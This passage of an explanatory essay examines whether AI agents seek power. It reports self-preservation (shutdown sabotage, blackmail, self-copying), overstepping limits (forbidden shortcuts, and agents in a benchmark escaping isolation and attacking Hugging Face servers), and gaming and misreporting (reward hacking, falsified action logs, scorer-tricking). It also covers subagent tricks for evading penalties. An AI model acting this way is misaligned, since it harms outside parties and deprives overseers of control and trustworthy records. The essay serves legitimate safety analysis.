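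They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals had a correlation of zero. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Preventing the agents from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had fewer options when they were next to each other and so did better apart. The same rule increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this tactic appeared fairly abruptly at some γ above 0.9.

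The corridor is good evidence that an agent can gain by restricting someone it has no wish to harm. But the correlations show only the direction of the effect, and its size could be small. In one comparison between short-sighted agents that could share a cell, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction reduced the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, a loss of about 4%, which is far from a catastrophe in Turner's sense.

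The design also favours conflict in two ways. The human cannot adapt to the AI, so it walks into traps that a person might learn to avoid. Each agent's reward also depends on where the other stands, so whenever the AI moves, all the rewards available to the human change. In the valley, by contrast, what people do with their five units makes no difference to the archive agent's goal. Harris and Suo say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, and that it would be good news if the effect turned out not to be robust.

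### Trade and the balance of strength

Even agents that compete for resources may do better by trading than by fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for legal conditions that would keep the peace between people and misaligned AI systems. They argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma by default. Whatever one side does, the other does better by permanently disempowering or destroying it, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

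Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the basic economic rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, hold property, and sue for damages. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would make little difference. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small trades over a long period, and an attack would end that trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trading would far exceed the gains from war, and compare this to how economic interdependence tends to promote peace between countries.

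Suppose people in the valley use their two units to make machine parts and sell them to the paperclip agent, which can then make three more paperclips a year. The agent makes eleven paperclips a year if it trades and ten if it takes the last two units. It therefore does better by trading, even if it would lose nothing in a fight.

But suppose the agent then invents a process that turns the same two units into four paperclips. Taking the units now yields twelve paperclips a year, while trading yields eleven. People are no worse at making parts than before, but they lose their protection because the agent has found a better use for their energy. The principle of comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. It explains why a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, but that gain is relative to having no dealings with the weaker party, not to taking its resources.

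Some writers expect powerful AI systems to cooperate with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, in their model, an agent trades only while trade yields more than force. They think it reasonable to assume that trade is the easier way to get resources from people, but only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Legal rights also depend on relative power, since a court can protect people's property only if it can enforce its rulings against the agent.

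A bargain can avoid war without any trade in goods. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains that, on his argument, both sides would do better to divide what is at stake roughly in proportion to their military strength than to fight. Suppose the paperclip agent has an 80% chance of winning a war that destroys three of the ten units. Fighting would give the agent 5.6 units on average and people 1.4, so both prefer any deal that gives people between 1.4 and 4.4 units, a range that includes the two units people need.

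If the agent instead has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1 units, it can expect 9.8 units from fighting. It will therefore reject any deal that gives people more than about 0.2 units, a tenth of what they need. Both sides could still avoid a war, but the peace would be a catastrophe for people. So the argument that rational agents avoid war does not by itself answer Turner's concern about what people can still do afterwards.

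Bargains can also fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. One is poor information, since AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret. The other is that neither side can make credible promises. If the paperclip agent's chance of winning will rise from 80% this year to 99% next year, it has little reason to keep a promise to leave people two units. People who foresee this may prefer fighting now, for an expected 1.4 units, to accepting 0.2 later.

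Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how far they improve, designing AI systems to be more like humans, and giving AI systems a role in democratic institutions. These measures could help while humans and AI systems are fairly evenly matched. A reader of his LessWrong introduction to the paper compared a much larger gap to the one between ants and humans, and thought that finding a way to negotiate would remove only a small part of the threat to the ants.

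### When taking power is the better option

An agent that would gain from power may still have a better option than seeking it. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out the conditions that must hold before an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it would seek power in harmful ways its designers did not intend. He admits that some of his earlier work relied on too vague an idea of instrumental convergence. He divides the conditions into three groups.

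The AI must have *agency*, meaning that it makes plans that drive its behaviour, carries them out consistently, and considers plans for taking power.

The *motivation* condition is that the AI must care about some result in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power but not have time to steal it.

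*Incentives*: the AI must prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative. This depends on its chance of success and on four other things:

- how satisfied it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue;
- how much it values the power it would get if it succeeded ("ambition");
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way ("inhibition");
- how much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt ("failure aversion").

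Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to give up her normal life and take on a new identity. Whether she does it depends on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to her in hiding, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught. Money is useful for almost any goal, but that doesn't settle whether she will steal it. This is a more exact version of Thorstad's point that wanting some power is different from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree.

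The same comparison applies in the valley. Suppose the paperclip agent has eight units and can try to take all ten, but will end up with nothing if it fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it has diminishing returns, so that x units are worth √x to it, the chance must be above 89%. If the archive agent's five units are secure, it should not try at any odds.

A reluctance to deceive people can also change the agent's decision. With a 90% chance of success, the original paperclip agent expects nine units from attempting a takeover, so it prefers the attempt to keeping eight. If it dislikes deception enough that a successful takeover is worth only 8.5 units, the attempt is worth 7.65, and it should keep its eight. People could therefore be safe from an agent with imperfect values if those values include some reluctance to deceive and some fear of failure.

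These protections mostly disappear if the agent can take over easily and in many ways. Failure is then too unlikely for fear of it to matter much, and the agent can probably find a method that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. A slight preference for ten units over eight is then enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk seem strong partly because they assume an agent in this position, which Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power similarly applies best to an agent with a good chance of gaining such power.

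Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because companies want systems that can carry out long projects. He is less sure about the incentives. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if capabilities increased extremely fast. But that agent would enter a world that already contained many slightly weaker AI systems, some guarding against it and others belonging to competitors.

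His hope of avoiding a single dominant agent depends on those other systems, but people who rely on one AI to restrain another are safe only while the first keeps working for them. The AIs meant to restrain an agent could join it instead, or each could pursue its own goal. In either case, people could lose control even if no single AI was strong enough to take it from them.

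## What current AI systems do

Whether an AI agent has a reason to take power depends on its options, its values and its chance of success. Experiments on language models can now vary some of these. The results provide evidence about the sixth premise of the argument, that trained systems pursue goals well enough for conclusions about optimal policies to apply to them. They can't refute a theorem about optimal policies, because nobody has shown that a large trained system follows an optimal policy.

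If that premise is true, models with different tasks should often use the same means, such as gaining extra resources or staying switched on, and should stop when these are no longer useful. Training that rewards success should make such behaviour more common wherever it helps to earn the reward. The argument also implies that people will be worse off as a result. One alarming transcript is weak evidence for any of this, because a model might disable an off switch for other reasons, such as confusing instructions or training text that contained many stories about machines doing so.

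### Shutdown tests and confusing instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did.

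One explanation is that o3 blocked the shutdown to complete its task, since it could not solve the remaining problems once it was off. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered another explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the model to finish the problems and had warned it about the shutdown, but had not said which should take priority. On this reading, o3 may have overridden the shutdown without intending to disobey.

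The drop from 79 runs to 7 fits this second explanation well. But in October 2025 Palisade changed the wording so that allowing the shutdown overrode every other instruction, and some models still resisted. Chin reports that xAI's Grok 4 interfered in about 90% of runs under the stronger wording, which ambiguity explains poorly.

Grok 4 may have resisted shutdown without reasoning about how to achieve a goal. Palisade's researchers suggested that training on maths and coding, which mainly rewards correct final answers, may teach models to get round obstacles. A model with that habit could remove a shutdown script without working out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing. Models also resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. Their resistance could be instrumental, because a model that will run again might still finish its problems later, but the models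 could equally have been imitating fictional machines that fear deletion.

Two other tests put models under heavier pressure. Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated office, where each learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and evidence that its developers would soon replace it. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring system in about 5%. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo said it was testing what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

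Anthropic later trained Claude on examples of its safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. According to Chin, this cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. The incentive in the scenario had not changed, so a policy that was optimal for the assigned task alone would still have used blackmail. The trained models must have been responding to something besides the task. They may also have recognized that they were being tested, since Claude blackmailed the executive much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning.

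### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation by checking whether a model's advice changed with the role it played. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation must decide whether to replace its AI model with a candidate that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. They counted a case of self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the deployed system while playing that role, but recommended replacing it while playing the candidate, given identical figures.

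Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Reversals were most common when the candidate was less than 2 points better. In the deployed role, models often mentioned switching costs that were not in the scenario, but in the candidate role they dismissed the same costs as negligible.

This inconsistency could reflect loyalty to an assigned role, like that of a lawyer who can argue either side of a case. To check, Migliarini and colleagues had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders with no role. The models' advice as the candidate mostly agreed with their advice as outsiders, but the most biased models' advice as the deployed system did not, which suggests that the prospect of replacement caused most of the distortion. The check is less convincing when the candidate is only slightly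 better. In those cases, one model, gpt-oss-20b, also preferred to keep the old system when judging as an outsider, so its unusual advice came when it played the candidate.

More reasoning weakened the models' tendency to protect themselves. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b reversed its advice in 69.8% of scenarios, and with a lot of reasoning it did so in 37.9%. If models protected themselves because they had reasoned that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened the tendency. The researchers also could not rule out that some models may have realised they were taking a test. The scenarios gave the models no further goal that staying in use would serve. A preference for staying in use is therefore evidence of a bias, but not of instrumental reasoning.

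A model with a low rate can still show poor judgement. In a test with real benchmark results and real model names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival at least half the time, including by some with lower scores. Accepting a lower-scoring replacement is poor advice to a customer, but a system that gives way too easily does not threaten anyone's control.

### Taking shortcuts at work

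A better test varies only how useful a power-gaining action is. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices*, using seven ordinary office tasks on simulated computers. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it must submit analyses before the company switches off the machine it is working on, and the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown controls.

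Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. In all but two runs, which the researchers judged by hand, a program checked the state of the computer to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result did not depend on how the agent described its behaviour.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had 168 runs and never took the shortcut.

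| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Agent is being watched | 6 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, and the agent's existence is at stake | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

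The two versions that permit the shortcut are the most informative. Making the shortcut useless reduced the count from 17 to 1, as we would expect if agents had instrumental reasons for taking it rather than a general habit of meddling with controls. Blocking the approved route had the largest effect because it made the shortcut more useful. Raising the stakes made no difference, but the theory gives little reason to expect one here, since agents finished about 99% of the tasks when the approved route was open and a shortcut could hardly improve their chances.

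The policy permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, so the 5.1% figure is not a rate of disobedience. The researchers also use the term "instrumental convergence" for some shortcuts that only loosely resemble self-preservation or resource acquisition.

The differences between models are harder to reconcile with a theory about optimal policies. When the approved route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and said that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, given the same task and incentive, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An agent that cared only about finishing would always take the shortcut when nothing else worked, but across all ten models, fewer than one run in five ended that way. Most of the models had evidently acquired some reluctance to break rules, and Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue take this kind of inhibition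 into account.

In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the blocked route.

Because the seven tasks have different aims, this study comes closer than the shutdown tests to showing that different goals lead to similar means, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that it does not establish convergence across final goals. The tasks were short, nobody outside the simulation could be harmed, and the researchers found no sign that any model was planning strategically against its users.

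### What training on reward does

Reinforcement learning rewards success directly, so it might strengthen instrumental behaviour. Yufei He and colleagues raised this possibility in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) and built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, to study it. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. A second AI model judges whether each answer shows the relevant behaviour.

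*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the benchmark to OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies saved at successive points in training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally from tasks such as maths and coding, where a program can check the answer and assign the reward.

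| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checked answers | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate of the behaviour rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting point. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues did not test the points in between.

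This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always leads to more power-seeking, but Turner's conjecture does not imply that idea. When a program checks a model's maths answers, the model gets no reward for acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. In a closed exam, the optimal policy is to answer the questions correctly.

The measurements are also rough. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200 and 88% for the final model. The average score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell less sharply than the rate, from 0.30 to 0.22. The researchers limited every response to 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, as such models often learn to do, more of their answers may have ended before they proposed any action. The benchmark measures only what a model writes about a scenario, and some of its prompts invite bad behaviour.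 One prompt is about how an AI would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including by steps that people might not notice.

Training a model on tasks where it can cheat to earn reward can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

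The bad behaviour seems to have spread because the model learned to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. This is not instrumental convergence, because the sabotage did not help the model earn its reward. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. If the model had turned to sabotage because sabotage was useful, being told this should have made little difference. A learned association of this kind could make a system dangerous in a way that neither the frequency claim nor the causal claim describes.

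OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides evidence of a more direct effect. It describes an OpenAI training run in which complex cheating became more common over time. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unlike the problems OLMo-3 was trained on, these tasks ran in environments where an agent could gain something by exploring. The training run contributed to the model behind the most serious incident of this kind so far.

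### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of text from a program by exploiting one specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution.

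The agents found an unapproved way to leave messages for one another and then gained access to the internet. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to examine what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which gave them control of some of its servers and a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

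The agents were trying to pass the evaluation. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret texts without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the texts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions to their tasks. It also says its version of the scorer never made the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

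Most of the agents that used the message board on the main day of the attack took part, and many of them had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Some agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. They could not question the internal model that made up the rest. Their scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, so that explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

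### Convergence or one badly specified task

The incident was much like what Turner's conjecture describes. OpenAI had not given any agent the goal of harming Hugging Face. The benchmark score was a proxy reward for skill at a permitted kind of hacking, and agents took control of other people's computers to raise it. Some went beyond what their own tasks required. OpenAI reports that they stopped considering what would help them individually and sought access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the resource acquisition on Bostrom's list, since the agents sought these things for possible later use.

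But convergence is a claim about agents with different goals, and these agents had almost the same goal. Their target programs varied, but they were all trying to satisfy the same scorer, and about 95% of the agents were copies of one model. The exam was also about breaking into computers, so the agents did not have to discover that this kind of power was useful.

Several factors made matters worse. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now says it should train them to stop safely when a task is impossible. It had also trained its models to collaborate in other settings, and it ran the evaluation without safeguards that its customers' systems have. In later tests, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software made the model more than 100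 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, so the behaviour was not simply the expression of a fixed goal.

The agents' behavior in the months before the attack is better evidence of convergence. From May 2026, agents in training runs had been leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet through the same internal service. In the first known message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had found a missing file. These agents had different tasks, but communication and internet access were useful for many of them. However, one company had trained them all in similar ways, so the evidence covers a narrow range of goals.

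Self-preservation, the best-known item on Bostrom's list, was much less evident. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help others trick the scorer. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to do this, but one that had adopted the group's success as its goal might, because the information from its failure would sometimes help the group more than its survival.

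People outside the experiment suffered real harm, which none of the laboratory tests could show, but this was far from a catastrophe in Turner's sense because they did not permanently lose control. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an external process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI later quarantined the model. The response was slow. A team at OpenAI had noticed the use of a message board in late May, but the company's security alerts did not lead it to the wider activity until 19 July.

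The agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of the technique. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people use the same records to find out what went wrong, so an agent can weaken human oversight without having any aim that concerns humans. According to Turner's causal claim, this is how a loss of control would begin.

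### Directed and incoherent failures

The conjecture is about systems that pursue a wrong goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the possibility that capable systems will more often fail in ways that serve no goal at all. It divides a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and *variance* measures how much the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a robot should pour 5 litres of water. If it always pours 8, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 9. If it pours 2 litres half the time and 8 litres the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 9, so its average squared error is again 9. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

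A system that reliably seeks power against its designers' wishes would have high bias, whereas failures due to variance would look more like industrial accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that models' errors tended to become more incoherent the longer they reasoned, even after accounting for task difficulty. In an artificial setting built to study the effect of model size, variance made up nearly all of the error as models grew larger.

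If this pattern continues, it weakens the sixth premise, because a theory of optimal policies poorly describes a system whose mistakes have no consistent direction. Disasters could still happen, but they would be blunders of a kind that Turner excluded from his conjecture.

A system can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 5, while a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but both kinds of error fall. The larger model is more reliable and comes closer to doing what its designers intended. That is an improvement if the intended objective is safe, but it would also make the model better at pursuing a faulty one.

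Measured coherence also depends on whether the researcher compares agents' individual actions or their goals. The actions of agents in the Hugging Face attack were often incoherent. They tried many different methods, got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to wait. One hesitated to do something it considered unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". But hundreds of them worked towards the same goal for days, even though they were wrong about what the scorer required.

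The office experiments show a similar mixture. When the approved route was blocked, whether an agent took the shortcut varied widely between models and tasks, but agents that took it usually acted in an orderly way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined 83 clear cases. In 74, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 78 it explained the shortcut as a way to complete the task. So a failure can be directed at a goal even when it is hard to predict whether it will occur.

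This kind of unpredictability offers little protection when many copies run at once. An action that only one agent in 10,000 would discover is likely to occur when a company starts tens of thousands of agents. In July 2026, the agents could also share what they found. After one found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack.

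## What happens when power gain or optimisation is limited

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered credentials and access because these seemed useful for their task. If the causal claim is right, penalising an agent for gaining power should prevent most catastrophes even if its goal is still wrong. Such a penalty therefore tests the claim and is also a possible safeguard. Limiting how hard an agent optimises tests something different, because it discourages extreme behaviour whether or not it involves power.

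### A penalty for changes in ability

Turner's safeguard, *attainable utility preservation*, keeps the agent's original reward but subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli defined it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses N *auxiliary goals*. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step.

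penalty = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|

score = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / (Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅))

R is the original, possibly faulty, reward function, and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. The division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, on which the agent could earn 4, 6 and 10 points after doing nothing, or 5, 6 and 8 after some action. Losses of ability count as much as gains, so the changes are 1, 0 and 2. The penalty is their sum, 3, or 0.15 after division by 20.

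Suppose λ is 2 and the agent has two plans. A modest plan earns 5 points and shifts attainable utilities by 0.1 after the division, while seizing a large stock of resources earns 10 points and shifts them by 4. The modest plan scores 5 − 2 × 0.1 = 4.8 and the seizure scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. The agent therefore prefers the modest plan, although the seizure still earns more under its original reward function.

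The agent's choice depends on the penalty's weight, λ. If λ is below about 1.3, the seizure scores higher than the modest plan, and if λ is above 50, doing nothing scores higher than both. The range between these limits shrinks as power becomes more rewarding. If the seizure earned more than 200 points, no weight would make the agent choose the modest plan, because any weight large enough to deter the seizure would also deter useful work. So a penalized agent gives up little reward when modest plans are nearly as good as ambitious ones, but a very capable agent may either still seize power or do nothing.

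Because the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the agent is not penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. This comparison also discourages it from resisting shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue most goals, so disabling the switch would greatly raise its attainable utilities and incur a large penalty. But doing nothing is not always a safe baseline, since a self-driving car that stops steering halfway through a bend will crash.

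The designer can choose the auxiliary goals without writing down human values. The method relies on the possibility that an agent's ability to pursue one goal rises and falls with its ability to pursue many others. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue fairly unrelated goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said he had wanted an agent that could be unaware of the true goal "and still come out on top in a sense".

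Turner's thesis formalises this as a game in which the designers reveal the true goal only after the agent has acted for a while. Turner can then measure side effects by how much they reduce the agent's ability to achieve that goal. If the cleaning robot spends the morning filling its tank from the tap, the owner loses a morning's work. If it also breaks its only mop, it cannot clean properly even after she corrects its goal. The penalty is meant to keep a wrong goal correctable rather than to make the agent useful, so it discourages breaking the mop but does little to stop the robot from filling its tank.

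### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tried the method in five small gridworlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. An agent without the penalty took that route, while an agent with a penalty based on randomly generated auxiliary goals took a longer one that left the box movable. In another, the agent could disable an off switch to prevent an imminent shutdown. An agent with the full penalty accepted the shutdown, but one penalised only for losses of ability disabled the switch.

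*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scaled this up to SafeLife, a set of randomly generated puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building or removing certain patterns. The side effects were damage to patterns unrelated to its task. The method used only one auxiliary goal, generated at random from a network trained to compress images of the game.

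On one set of easy levels, the penalised agent caused about 28% as much damage as an agent trained without the penalty using PPO, a standard algorithm. On levels with more patterns to disturb, it caused about 63% as much damage and earned less reward for the task. Surprisingly, a single random goal helped even though it contained no information about which patterns the designers wanted to protect.

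These results are only weak evidence for the causal claim. The stuck box and the ruined pattern are side effects, not ways for the agent to gain power over anyone. The off-switch case is closer to the danger Turner had in mind, but it is one toy example. The penalty also counts losses of ability, so when it prevents damage, that does not show that seeking power caused the damage. A cleaner test would give agents the same faulty goal, penalise only gains in power, and check whether lasting harm to people disappeared.

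The experiments also have little bearing on how many unaligned goals are catastrophic. If the penalty worked for very capable agents, designers could make many dangerous goals safe by adding it to each one. The frequency claim could still be true of goals without the penalty, but it would be a weaker reason to expect disaster.

### Acting through another agent

The penalty measures only what the agent itself could do. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Stuart Armstrong argues that in many circumstances an agent can build a second agent, or *subagent*, without triggering the penalty. The subagent can then become very powerful and reshape the world, and the agent that built it is still not penalised.

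Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal gives one point for reaching the garden, which takes it four moves. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot builds a second robot that has no penalty in its reward function and waits a few steps before starting work. The first robot can still reach the garden in four moves, so its attainable utility stays at 0.73 and it receives no penalty. From then on, the first robot does nothing, which never incurs a penalty because the formula compares each action with doing nothing.

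The first robot has to give up some control for this to work. If it could command the second robot, its own attainable utilities would rise, because they would include whatever the second robot could do on command. A larger set of auxiliary goals also makes this harder, because the second robot must leave the first robot's prospects for all of them unchanged. But a clever enough second robot might manage that, and the first robot only has to make the penalty smaller than the benefit.

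One reply is to use the agent's own primary goal as the auxiliary goal. An agent builds a powerful helper to advance that goal. The agent is penalised if the helper improves its prospects for the goal, but it seems to have little reason to build a helper that cancels out the improvement to avoid the penalty.

This reply has two weaknesses. The agent could build a helper that is slightly worse at the task than the agent would be if it tried. The agent's own best prospects would hardly change, while the helper did the work that the penalty discouraged the agent from doing. The change also removes some protection against side effects. A paperclip maker that destroys a painting may be exactly as able to make paperclips as before, so it would incur no penalty.

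If a subagent does take over, people lose control because some agent gained power, as the causal claim predicts. The objection therefore counts more against the safeguard than against the claim. The penalty is a proxy for power, and like other proxies it can fail once an agent optimises against it.

The later paper *Be Considerate* (2021) changes the penalty to account for an action's effects on other agents, which may prevent some harms that don't show up in the agent's own abilities. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to present-day AI agents. They point out that the original method requires the agent's best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

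Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller models, that score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a person. The penalty weight automatically rises after every harmful action and falls after every harmless one. If the target is a 5% rate of harmful actions, each harmful action raises the weight 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, so the weight holds steady when one action in 20 is harmful.

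Overman and Bayati tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. The weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them, and the rate of violations closely matched the target. But the guarantee applies to an average over many actions, and the system has to detect each harmful action afterwards to adjust the weight. This makes the guarantee useful for mistakes people can recover from, but much less reassuring about a takeover, because a takeover would have to succeed only once.

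### Choosing at random from the best plans

Designers can limit how hard the agent pursues the reward instead of changing the reward itself. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser starts with a *base distribution* of plans, such as the plans people would ordinarily carry out. It ranks them by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction, and picks one at random.

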